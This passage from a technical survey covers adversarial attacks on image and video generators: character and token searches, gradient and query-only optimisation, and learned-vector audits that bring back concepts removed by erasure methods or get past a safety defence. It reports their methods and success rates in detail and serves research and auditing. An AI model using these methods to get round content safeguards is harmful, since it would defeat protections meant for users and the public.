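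| Attack | Embedding similarity, short | CLIP score, short | Embedding similarity, long | CLIP score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| PGD | 0.653 | 0.263 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| Genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

On short prompts, the three older searches ranked in the same order as in the first study, but the genetic algorithm lowered the CLIP score by only 0.022, compared with 0.074 in that study. On long prompts, the genetic algorithm reduced the embedding similarity to 0.797 but did not change the CLIP score, and PGD raised the score slightly. As with dialect words, the added context probably helps because several other words still point to the right subject.

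CAHS-Attack did far more damage, partly because it can also alter characters in the original prompt. In a prompt as short as "A photo of a bicycle", those changes can fall inside the only word that names the subject. When Xia and colleagues ran only the search for added characters, the CLIP score on short prompts was 0.259, almost the same as for the older genetic attack. Altering characters inside the prompt, without adding any, lowered the score to 0.163, so most of the gain came from damaging the original words. MMA-Diffusion, another encoder-guided method, uses gradients to select tokens and is included in later filter comparisons.

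### Gradients through the whole generator

An attacker with access to the whole generator can check each trial prompt against the picture it produces. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with a white-box method called Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models. The method generates a picture, runs a classifier on it, and traces gradients from the classifier's output back through the image model and the text encoder to the words of the prompt. An attacker guided only by the text encoder lacks this feedback from the picture.

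The attack may replace words or add new ones, but it protects the noun that names the subject. A prompt for a silver salmon always keeps "silver salmon". The obstacle is that a prompt contains either one word or another, with nothing in between for a gradient to follow. Du and colleagues got around this with the Gumbel-Softmax, a formula that turns the choice of a word into a weighted mixture. For each open position, the attack stores a score ωᵢ for every word i in the vocabulary, adds random noise gᵢ, and computes the weight

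pᵢ = exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The text encoder then receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by p. The temperature τ controls how mixed this average is. Suppose that only "feather" and "magician" are available and that their scores, including noise, are 2 and 1. At τ = 1, the mixture is 73% "feather" and 27% "magician". At τ = 0.1, it is more than 99.99% "feather", so the average is almost the embedding of a real word, yet the weights still vary smoothly with the scores. The noise can give other words the highest score, so the search explores more of the vocabulary.

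Over 100 search steps, the attack adjusts the scores so that the classifier becomes less confident in the right subject and more confident in a wrong one. Two penalties keep the prompt readable and close in meaning to the original. The attack then samples up to 100 prompts from the learned scores and generates a picture from each. An attempt succeeds if the classifier no longer names the original subject.

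| Prompts | Random changes | Auto-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% |

The attack's advantage over random changes is modest on short prompts and much larger on long ones. On long prompts, however, the random changes also altered the text less, with an average text similarity to the originals of 0.94, against 0.84 for the attack. Removing the penalties raised the attack's success rate on long prompts to 91.3% but lowered the text similarity to 0.37.

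These rates probably overstate how often the generator failed. Many of the altered short prompts describe two things, such as a weasel and an elephant. If the generator draws both correctly and the classifier labels the picture as an elephant, the attack counts as a success. This may be one reason why random changes succeeded so often. The classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures, and the best one recognised 84.0% of those generated from unaltered short prompts. Du and colleagues repeated the evaluation with several classifiers and counted an attack as failed if any of them recognised the subject. The rates hardly changed, at 91.1% and 81.8%. Using several classifiers gives some protection against the errors of a single one, but each still assigned only one label to a picture with two subjects.

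### Why the generator fails

Du and colleagues offer several explanations for why these prompts succeeded, and two of them concern the image model more than the text encoder. The first is that some subjects take shape earlier in denoising than others. In a long description of a mountain, replacing "peak" with "peafowl" made the mountain disappear. They compared the picture at each step with the finished picture and found that different subjects approach their final form at different speeds. They suggest that the faster subject determines the outline, which prevents the slower one from forming.

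To rule out context effects within the encoder, they encoded a mountain prompt and a peafowl prompt separately and joined the two embeddings. The resulting image showed almost nothing of the mountain. This is only one pair of subjects, but it suggests that the image model can drop a subject even when the encoder has processed it without interference. A search based only on embeddings could not directly predict this.

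Subjects with similar outlines can also merge. A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a fish. When the researchers ran the first eight steps with a salmon prompt and then switched to a feather prompt, the generator turned the rough fish into a feather. Switching from salmon to "magician" in the same way produced nothing like a magician, presumably because the outlines differ too much.

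A third explanation is double meaning. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, and "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced sports equipment. Most people would also take the longer prompt to mean sports equipment, so the image is hardly an error by the generator, even though the attack succeeds by the classifier's standard. The supplement adds word order as a fourth possible cause. In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. The two replaced words differ in importance as well as position, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of order.

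Du and colleagues also typed some of the prompts into Midjourney and DALL·E 2 without adjusting them. The supplement shows 15 prompts for Midjourney and ten for DALL·E 2 as evidence that the attack transfers. They report no success rate and did not compare the results with those for random pairs of subjects. Some of these pictures may therefore show a general difficulty with unusual combinations, which users would encounter without any attack.

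### Steering towards a chosen object or style

Replacing a subject with a particular new one is harder than making it disappear. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested replacement on 100 hand-made pairs of sentences that differ by only one noun. The attack had to replace the object named in one sentence with the object named in the other, without affecting the rest of the picture.

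Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, pursued a similar aim on Stable Diffusion 2.1, another CLIP-based model. They generated ten reference pictures of the target, for example a toucan, and used CLIP's image encoder to turn them into vectors. They then searched for a prompt whose text vector was as similar as possible to these image vectors. The reference pictures were needed only once, and the search generated no images.

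The search works on token embeddings, so its results must be converted back into words. In the earlier example with a horse and a camel, the search found a vector that worked, but the nearest real token was "cow". Zhang, Wang and Liu avoid this problem by keeping two versions of each added embedding. One can move freely, and the other, the proxy, is always the nearest embedding of a real token. Each step runs the proxy through the encoder and uses the resulting gradient to move the free version. If "cow" scores badly, this is detected during the search, and the free version keeps moving until another token is nearest. The final proxies correspond exactly to tokens, so the conversion loses nothing.

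The attack either replaced words other than nouns or added five tokens to the end of the prompt. It could not use tokens from the target's name or from closely related words. The tests combined 100 clean prompts with ten target objects and four target styles, such as watercolour. In the middle column below, a prompt appears to count as successful if any of its ten images shows the target. The right-hand column gives the average share of images that show the target.

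| Target and attack | Success within ten images | Average per image |
|---|---|---|
| Object, clean prompt | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Object, replaced words | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Object, added tokens | 35.1% | 17.9% |
| Style, clean prompt | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| Style, replaced words | 29.8% | 10.6% |
| Style, added tokens | 28.3% | 10.5% |

Auto-attack, which the researchers included for comparison, had a success rate of at most 4.8% on objects. It was designed to remove a subject, not to produce a chosen one, so this result is a poor measure of its strength. Success rose sharply with the number of altered words. Adding one token succeeded in 4.8% of cases and adding five in 35.1%. Replacing only the verbs succeeded in 14.7%, while replacing verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs together succeeded in 44.8%.

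The style attack did less well because it also had to preserve the original object. It used a mask much like that of Zhuang and colleagues, but for the opposite purpose, to mark the dimensions that should stay the same. Without this restriction, the success rate for added tokens rose from 28.3% to 66.5%, and the share of images that still showed the original object fell from 87.8% to 71.4%.

Some words that the search found have an understandable link to the target. One prompt that produced a tractor contained "deere", as in the manufacturer John Deere. Here the result comes from a real association that the encoder learned and a list of synonyms left out, not from an error on a meaningless string.

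Zhang, Wang and Liu also provide the clearest measurement of how much it helps to match a prompt's embedding to the target. From the prompts with added tokens, they selected those that CLIP itself classified as descriptions of the target. Of these, 66.9% produced the target within ten images, compared with 21.8% of all the adversarial prompts. Matching the embedding therefore helps considerably, but about a third of the matching prompts still failed to produce the target in any of the ten images.

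The image model's first denoising step may explain part of the difference. For successful prompts with one added token, the researchers looked at the attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture responds to the prompt. In 83.6% of cases, they could already recognise the subject in the first map. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that early outlines matter. But they inspected only successful prompts, so the result doesn't show how often the target appears in the first map and is then lost.

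### Tests on newer encoders

The results so far, most of them from 2023 and 2024, come almost entirely from versions of Stable Diffusion with a single CLIP encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the cosine objective to SDXL by lowering the average similarity across its two CLIP encoders. The attack could change one or two characters but could not create a new English word, such as by turning "cat" into "car". With two changed characters, two of five sample captions led to completely different pictures. A second CLIP encoder was evidently not enough to stop the attack, though five captions are too few to estimate a success rate.

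*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) went furthest beyond CLIP by testing video generators. It adapted the five-character attack to each generator's own text encoder and reported the best result from the greedy, genetic and PGD searches. It compared this with a query-only attack that tries 64 candidate words and inserts the one that produces the worst video. Both columns show the drop in a score for how well the video matches the prompt, which was 80 to 83 points before the attack.

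| Video generator | Text encoder | Five-character attack | One inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 3.3 points | 25.1 points |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 2.8 points | 24.7 points |
| Open-Sora | T5 | 2.4 points | 30.1 points |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 0.8 points | 21.4 points |

The five-character attack moved the embeddings a long way, but the size of the shift had a rank correlation near zero with the loss in the video. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder's embeddings are a poor predictor of a video generator's output.

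This resistance cannot be credited to the newer encoders, because ModelScope, which uses CLIP and builds on Stable Diffusion, lost only 3.3 points. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues kept only prompts that all four generators handled well. The comparison also favours the inserted word, because that word can add a new subject. When "pomelo" is placed before a prompt for a cat eating from a bowl, a generator that shows less of the cat is partly following the prompt.

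HunyuanVideo had the smallest loss from the five-character attack, but it rewrites prompts before generating a video. Rewriting could remove the stray characters, so we can't tell from this result whether Llama is harder to mislead than CLIP. For still images, the same attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1, with and without access to T5, would be a more direct test.

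## Audits that change the embedding vectors directly

The encoder-guided attacks described above all produce text that someone can type. An auditor who runs a generator on their own computer can drop this requirement and change the embedding vectors directly. This makes the search much easier, but the auditor learns less about what other people could do with the generator.

The simplest version makes a small change to each token embedding. If the tokens of a prompt have the embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the auditor replaces each eᵢ with

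eᵢ + dᵢ, where ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ r

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the change and r is a limit the auditor chooses. For example, adding a change of (0.03, −0.04) to the embedding (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.63, 0.76), and the length of the change is 0.05. Researchers call this a continuous perturbation because the change can take any value within the limit. Without the limit, the change could turn "horse" into "camel", and the test would show only that the generator can draw camels.

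Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the model. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed the token embeddings of language models and set r to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a model's embeddings.

### Why vectors are easier to search than words

Suppose the auditor wants to raise a score s, such as the similarity between a prompt embedding and the embedding of "a camel". For a small change d, the new score is approximately

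s(e + d) ≈ s(e) + g · d

where g is the gradient, a list of how steeply the score rises with each number in e. The best change of length r points in the same direction as g. If g is (3, 4) and r is 0.1, the best change is (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the score by about 0.5. One backward calculation through the model gives the gradient for every number of every token at once. The auditor takes a step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps.

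Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five free positions allow about 3 × 10²³ possible strings. A gradient can help identify promising swaps, but its approximation holds only near the starting point, and each swap moves far from it. Xhonneux and colleagues, who needed many adversarial examples to train language models against attacks, found that searching among tokens took about 128.5 times as much computation per example as perturbing embedding vectors.

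This method does not work on a service that accepts only text. The user has no weights from which to calculate a gradient, and could not submit the resulting vector anyway, because the service takes every token embedding from a fixed table that almost never contains e + d. Some query-only attacks do search among vectors, using the returned images to guide the search, but they have to convert the result into tokens before submitting it.

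### Converting a vector back into words

The usual way to convert perturbed vectors back into text is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it. Suppose embeddings had one component and the vocabulary had two tokens, one at 0 and one at 1. If a perturbation moves the first token's vector from 0 to 0.4, the nearest token is still the one at 0, so the projection returns the original prompt.

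Moving the vector to 0.6 instead would give the token at 1. The text changes this time, but the text encoder receives 1 rather than the 0.6 that the auditor tested, so the picture may be quite different. The search for a camel failed in this way when it ended at "cow". In general, a vector returns to its own token whenever the perturbation is shorter than half the distance to the closest other token.

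In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They took texts from six tasks, including classifying tweets and summarising news, and moved the embeddings by one gradient step. They then used cosine similarity to find the token closest to each perturbed vector. The vectors shifted in all six tasks, but no token changed. Even in the closest case, a vector's similarity to its original token exceeded its similarity to any other token by 0.073.

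The perturbation was small, though. The limit of 0.1 applied to all the tokens of a text together, so the average token moved by at most 0.0075, and by only 0.0013 in the news summaries. Larger changes would eventually reach the embeddings of other tokens.

Small changes to the vectors can still lower a model's scores considerably. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, gradient-based perturbations cut the average score of a model trained sequentially on the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3. The two tests may have used different perturbations, but together they suggest that a model can react strongly to vectors that convert back to the original text.

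In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) tried to relate word changes to embedding changes. They replaced words in film reviews and news items and recorded how far this shifted the output of a text classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model. They then looked for the smallest perturbation of the original embeddings that shifted the output by the same amount. Depending on the setting, they discarded between 8% and 25% of the cases because they found no close match.

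The number of replaced words only moderately predicted the size of the matching perturbation, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.68. For example, two edits of a report about a battery recall each replaced five words. One made the classifier move the report from technology to business, while the other left it in technology with 90% confidence.

A second network, trained to predict the size of the matching perturbation from the edited text, did much better, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. But when the researchers trained it on news and tested it on film reviews, the correlation fell to 0.64, about what they got by counting the replaced words.

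An attacker with a useful vector needs the opposite conversion, from vector to sentence, which *PerturbScore* does not provide. It matches text changes to vector changes by how much they shift the output, so two matched changes can differ completely in meaning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changes with similar effects are not necessarily equal in nature.

Both studies concern language models and generated no images. Nearest-token projection works the same way on CLIP's token embeddings, but the distances between those embeddings may differ, and the projection may lose a different share of perturbations.

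### Learning a vector for a personal object

Textual inversion sets no limit on how far a vector may move. Gal and colleagues developed it so that people could add their own objects to a generator's vocabulary. Imagine someone who owns a blue teapot with a chipped spout and wants pictures of that particular teapot. They have a few photographs of it, and they invent a placeholder word, S*, whose vector v the method then learns:

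1. Compress one of the photographs into the grid that the image model works on, and add random noise.
2. Let the model predict that noise, using the prompt "a photo of S*".
3. Compare the prediction with the noise that was actually added, and adjust v to reduce the error.
4. Repeat with other photographs, other noise and other amounts of it.

The weights of the model stay fixed throughout. In symbols, the method looks for

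v* = argmin over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c(v), t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy photograph at step t, c(v) is the prompt embedding with v in place of S*, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of the noise. Suppose the noise is (1, −1). A prediction of (0.6, −0.6) has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If adjusting v moves the prediction to (0.9, −0.9), the error falls to 0.02. A vector that helps the model separate the teapot from the noise also guides the model towards that teapot when it starts from noise alone.

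The owner can then write "S* on a beach" like any other prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the vector for S* has 768 numbers, which can capture details that the word "teapot" doesn't specify, such as this teapot's glaze and chip. Replacing the vector with its nearest token would probably lose those details.

### What erased models can still draw

Because textual inversion leaves the weights alone, it can also test whether a model has really lost a concept. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) used it to audit seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests included ten everyday objects, such as a church, a parachute and a golf ball. A classifier checked 500 pictures of each object, generated first with the object's ordinary name in the prompt and then with a learned vector in its place. The table gives the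 average share of pictures in which the classifier recognised the object.

| Erasure method | Ordinary name | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% |
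| Average | 9.9% | 57.9% |

The baseline for the 57.9% average is the 77.9% that the classifier recognised in pictures from the unaltered model. Learned vectors also brought back artists' styles. People rated the resemblance to an artist's real work at 3.7 out of 5 with a learned vector, compared with 1.31 with the artist's name.

The last two methods in the table only steer generation, without changing the model's weights, so it was clear from the start that the model still contained the objects. For the five methods that change the weights, the average rose from 3.5% to 50.0%.

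Results also varied by object. With Forget-Me-Not, recognition of parachutes rose from 2.0% to 93.4%, but recognition of churches stayed at zero. A zero is weaker evidence than a high score, because a longer or better search might have found a vector that works.

A high score could also mislead if textual inversion can teach a model entirely new things through a single vector, because recovering a church would then not show that the model had kept any knowledge of churches. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse in Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably absent from the training data. These results make retained knowledge the more likely explanation for a high score, though textual inversion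 didn't fail completely on unfamiliar concepts.

Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure acts like a filter on the input. The erased model no longer links the concept's name to its image, but it can still generate the image from a different vector. Their evidence is that vectors learned on an erased model also produce the concept on the original one. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) reports the same result and takes it as a sign that the erased models inherited these vectors' meaning from the original. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) points out that when a method changes only the text encoder, some prompt embedding must still restore the concept, because the image model is unchanged.

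### Text and vectors on the same erased models

*Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares text-level and embedding-level attacks. Han and colleagues applied four erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to recover concepts of different breadth: dogs in general, one breed (the English springer) and the style of Van Gogh. UnlearnDiff and Ring-A-Bell search for text prompts. Concept Inversion, the audit by Pham and colleagues, uses a vector learned on one of the erased models, whereas Han and colleagues learned their vectors on the original model alone. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the concept, averaged over the four erased models.

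| Attack | What it changes | Dog | English springer | Van Gogh style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.3% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiff | Text | 55.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text | 54.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Concept Inversion, from Forget-Me-Not | Vector | 87.8% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Concept Inversion, from Ablating Concepts | Vector | 83.0% | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| Han and colleagues | Vector | 94.5% | 42.8% | 45.3% |

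Text prompts brought back dogs in more than half of the pictures. For the springer and Van Gogh, they did little or no better than the ordinary name, while embedding vectors still recovered the concept in a substantial share of pictures. Many prompts lead to some kind of dog, but probably few combinations of tokens describe one breed or one painter without the name.

The comparison is complicated because Forget-Me-Not had hardly erased the animals before any attack (65% for dogs and 69% for springers), which raises most of the averages in those columns. The attacks also differ in more than whether they produce text or vectors. For example, Ring-A-Bell searches with the text encoder alone, while the vector attacks also use the image model. To isolate the effect of having to use words, researchers could convert the learned vectors to their nearest tokens and test those on the same models.

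A vector learned on one erased model does not always work on another, although all four use the same text encoder. The Concept Inversion vector for dogs from the Forget-Me-Not model averaged 89.7% on the other three models. The equivalent vector for springers reached 92% on its own model but only 6.3% on the others. When Han and colleagues plotted the vectors that restored one narrow concept, those from different models mostly formed separate clusters, which fits the poor transfer.

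Han and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because they learned the vectors without using an erased model. This is again the looser sense of the term, and someone still has to insert the vectors into the erased model.

### What a user could obtain

These audits measure what a model retains, but a user of a text-only service may have no way to obtain it. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, example pictures and considerable computing power, and who knows the erasure method. Their only restriction is that the attacker may not change the weights, because retraining the model on example pictures would trivially restore the concept. A real attacker could change the weights, or download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The setup is therefore more useful for inspecting a model than for predicting how people will misuse it.

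The reply is weaker when a developer publishes the weights of an erased model, because users can then insert vectors. In that case, Pham and colleagues' finding that erasure gives "a false sense of security" applies directly.

For a hosted service, the audits show that a risk remains but not how large it is. If a model can still draw a concept, some prompt might produce it, and the dog results show that this sometimes happens. The low text-level results for Van Gogh, 0.0% and 1.3%, offer limited reassurance because they come from only two searches. A developer can use a vector audit as an early warning, but needs tests with actual prompts to estimate what users will get.

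### Moving a learned vector to another generator

Operators can also insert vectors, since they control the inside of their own systems. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that places learned vectors in front of the prompt embedding, one for each of four categories of unsafe content, to steer the picture towards a safe version of the request. A separate network estimates how risky the prompt is, as a number γ between 0 and 1, and multiplies each vector by γ. A harmless prompt gets a γ near 0 and stays almost unchanged.

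On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the defence reduced the average share of unsafe pictures across the four categories from 38.19% to 2.36%, as judged by an automatic checker. The CLIP score for harmless prompts dropped only slightly, from 26.56 to 26.30. The defence also reduced the unsafe share under two text-level attacks, from 13.75% to 1.25% for one and from 8.40% to 0.42% for the other.

Jing and colleagues did more damage by perturbing the summary vector that the risk network receives. The network's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.13% to 69.63%, and the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. A user who can only enter text could not make this change directly.

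The researchers also used vectors trained on one generator on others without retraining. Vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained effective on version 1.5, which has the same text encoder. Their protection was moderately weaker on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, but they still cut the share of unsafe sexual images on SDXL by over 18%.

Jing and colleagues attribute the drop to the text encoders' mismatched dimensions. A vector with 768 numbers doesn't fit into Stable Diffusion 2, which uses 1,024 per position, or SDXL, which uses 2,048, unless someone pads or otherwise converts it.

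Making the vector the right size would not be enough, because the same vector can mean different things in different encoders. Suppose two encoders each produce two numbers, and (1, 0) means "horse" in the first but "camel" in the second. An image generator that uses the second encoder would accept the first encoder's horse vector but produce a camel. SDXL may be a partial exception, because one of its two encoders is the CLIP model from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

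When Jing and colleagues trained new vectors for each version, the share of unsafe images was very low on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2 and 2.1. The method therefore works with either encoder, and the loss of effectiveness on Stable Diffusion 2 comes from reusing the old vectors. The size of that loss is harder to judge because the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had filtered its training data, which left fewer unsafe images to prevent.

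The success on version 1.5 is also an easy case, since its image model is closely related to version 1.4's and the text encoder is identical. The springer vectors are a harder test. They lost most of their effect even though the encoder was the same and only the erasure differed. A shared text encoder ensures that a vector fits and enters the image model in the same form, but the image model must also respond to it in the same way.

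## Experiments that see only the generated images

Customers of a hosted generator see only the pictures it returns, but they can still search for adversarial prompts automatically by scoring each picture with their own classifier and using the scores to choose the next prompt. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested such searches on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with harmless targets. In one example, a short nonsense string in front of "a picture of a mountain" made the generator draw dogs.

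### A search that moves between vectors and words

In these experiments, the attacker chooses four tokens. The search works on token embeddings but converts every proposal into text before testing it:

1. Propose four vectors of 768 numbers each, or 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers in total.
2. Replace each vector with the nearest permitted token.
3. Submit the four tokens as a prompt, generate five pictures and score them with a classifier.
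4. Use the score to propose new vectors, and return to step 2.

The classifier is ResNet18, a network that sorts pictures into ImageNet classes, such as "violin" or "goldfinch". If p is the probability it gives to the target class, the loss for one picture is −log p. A probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0, and 50% gives 0.69. The goal of the search is to lower the average loss over the five pictures.

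The nearest-token projection comes before the scoring, so every score belongs to a real prompt. But a small step often leaves the prompt unchanged, and any difference in score then comes from random variation between images.

Maus and colleagues took the token embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. The search uses them only as a map of the vocabulary and never runs the text encoder on a prompt. The embeddings don't have to come from the target model either, since a parallel experiment on the language model Vicuna used embeddings from a small BERT model. It is therefore fair to call the method query-only, although a strict reading of "black-box" might exclude it, and the researchers did not try embeddings from an unrelated model on the image generator.

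### Square Attack

Maus and colleagues compared two ways of proposing new vectors. The simpler one comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), who developed *Square Attack* to fool image classifiers. Their algorithm changes the colours inside a randomly placed square of a picture, and keeps the change only if the classifier's scores move in the desired direction. The squares shrink as the search goes on. On ImageNet classifiers, the method needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than a leading earlier attack of the same kind.

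The version for prompts selects a random tenth of the embedding's 3,072 numbers instead of a square, because neighbouring numbers in an embedding aren't related the way neighbouring pixels are. It then draws several sets of new values for the selected numbers and tests each set. If the current loss is 2.9 and three candidates score 3.1, 2.9 and 2.4, the search moves to the third. If none scores below 2.9, it keeps the current values.

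The search also divides its step size by the spread of the latest losses. When all candidates project to the same tokens, their losses are about the same, so the next steps are larger and more likely to reach a different word.

### Trust-region Bayesian optimisation

Square Attack keeps only the best point it has found. Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier results to build a statistical model of the loss, and updates it after each new result. The model predicts the loss at every untested point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If it predicts a loss of 2.0 ± 0.1 at point A and 2.2 ± 1.0 at point B, A has the slightly lower predicted loss, but B may be more useful to test because its loss could plausibly be 1.2.

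This works badly in 3,072 dimensions, because even thousands of tests leave almost all of the space unexplored, and the method uses too many of them on distant, uncertain regions. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson et al., 2019) addresses this problem with TuRBO, which confines the search to a trust region, a box around the best point so far, and fits a model only to that neighbourhood. TuRBO can search several boxes at once, testing more points in the promising ones.

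TuRBO resizes the box according to its results. *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists typical settings. On the method's internal scale, each side starts at 0.8 and doubles after three consecutive improvements, up to a maximum of 1.6. It halves after a run of failures. If the side falls below 0.0078, which takes seven halvings from 0.8, TuRBO abandons the box and starts again elsewhere.

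Restarting discards what the old local model learned. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) still describes combining efficient local search with a consistent global model as an unsolved problem.

### How often the searches succeeded

Maus and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, the search could use any token, including the target's name. The second banned every token that alone gave the target class a probability above about 5%. The third kept this ban and required the four tokens to come before a prompt for something else: "a picture of a dog", "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean".

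The search for each target could use up to 5,000 prompts in the first two tasks and 10,000 in the third. It stopped early after 1,000 prompts without progress, or 3,000 in the third task. A search succeeded if the classifier ranked the target class first in most of the five pictures. The broader classes in the table combine several ImageNet classes. For example, "wolf" includes timber wolf and red wolf.

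| Task | TuRBO, single classes | Square Attack, single classes | TuRBO, broader classes | Square Attack, broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 18.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Related tokens banned | 58.3% | 8.3% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Before a contrary prompt | 25.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% |

The 18.5% and 58.3% success rates cover different sets of classes, so the rise between them is not evidence that banning related words made the task easier. The first rate covers 400 randomly chosen classes. For the second task, Maus and colleagues chose 12 classes already solved in the first, so the comparable starting point is 12 out of 12. With related words banned, TuRBO solved seven of them and Square Attack solved one.

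The 18.5% is surprisingly low, since all 400 classes had single-token names that a person could simply have typed. The figure mostly reflects how hard it is to find a good word by searching through 3,072 dimensions, and is little evidence of whether Stable Diffusion can draw these objects.

By a more lenient measure, the search succeeded if it found a prompt with a lower loss than both the class name alone and "a picture of a" followed by the name. TuRBO succeeded for 36.8% of the 400 classes and for ten of the 12 in the second task. Square Attack succeeded for seven of the 12, although the classifier assigned most of the resulting images to the target class for only one. The plain class names were probably weak prompts by this classifier's standard, so they were not very hard to beat.

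At least one figure for Square Attack is wrong. On the broader classes with related tokens banned, the paper reports 0% for the majority measure but 10% for prompts that passed both measures, which is impossible. TuRBO's advantage is too large for such an error to explain. Maus and colleagues included a search that picks tokens at random in their language-model experiments but not in their image results, so it is unclear how much of TuRBO's success comes from its statistical model and how much from making thousands of attempts.

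Some successful prompts make sense in hindsight. The tokens "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" turned a picture of the ocean into pictures of aircraft, and "wwii" is understandably linked to old warplanes. Other prompts work only in combination. The prompt "louisiana argon hilton deta" produced lizards, but none of its four tokens did so alone, so a filter that checks words one at a time would find none to block.

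### Estimating a slope without gradients

Another approach tries to recover the gradient itself from scores. This is called zeroth-order optimisation, because it uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Let f(x) be the score that the attacker gets at point x. The attacker picks a random direction u, takes a small step μ forwards and backwards along it, and calculates

g = [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] / (2μ) · u

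*High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order (Stochastic) Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses this symmetric form. If the two scores are 0.62 and 0.58 and μ is 0.1, the slope along u is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. The attacker needs two evaluations to compute it.

One slope gives little information about the other directions. Suppose x has two components, the true gradient is (1, −0.5), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The slope along u is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, as above, and g is (0.12, 0.16), whose second component has the wrong sign. Measuring along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gives a slope of 1.1 and an estimate of (0.88, −0.66). The two estimates take four evaluations in total and add up to the true gradient, (1, −0.5).

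The same procedure in 3,072 dimensions takes 6,144 evaluations per gradient, more than the entire budget in two of Maus and colleagues' tasks. In practice, attackers average over fewer random directions and accept an imprecise estimate. According to *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020), the variance of a two-point estimate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) explains that averaging b estimates divides the variance by b but takes up to 2b queries. It also describes a version that needs only one query per estimate, but its results vary much more.

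Image generators add more error because the same prompt gives a different score each time. If the scores of single pictures have a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope in the example has an error of about 0.35, which is larger than the slope of 0.2. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 50 pictures at each of the two points.

*ConceptMix++* (2025) encountered both difficulties in a harmless setting, where it reworded prompts to help generators draw what a benchmark specified. It compares its method to finite differences, but warns that a single change of wording can make the result much worse, because words are discrete and generation is random. It therefore gives a language model the whole history of prompts, scores and comments, and continues from the best prompt so far rather than the latest.

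### Query-only and encoder-guided attacks compared

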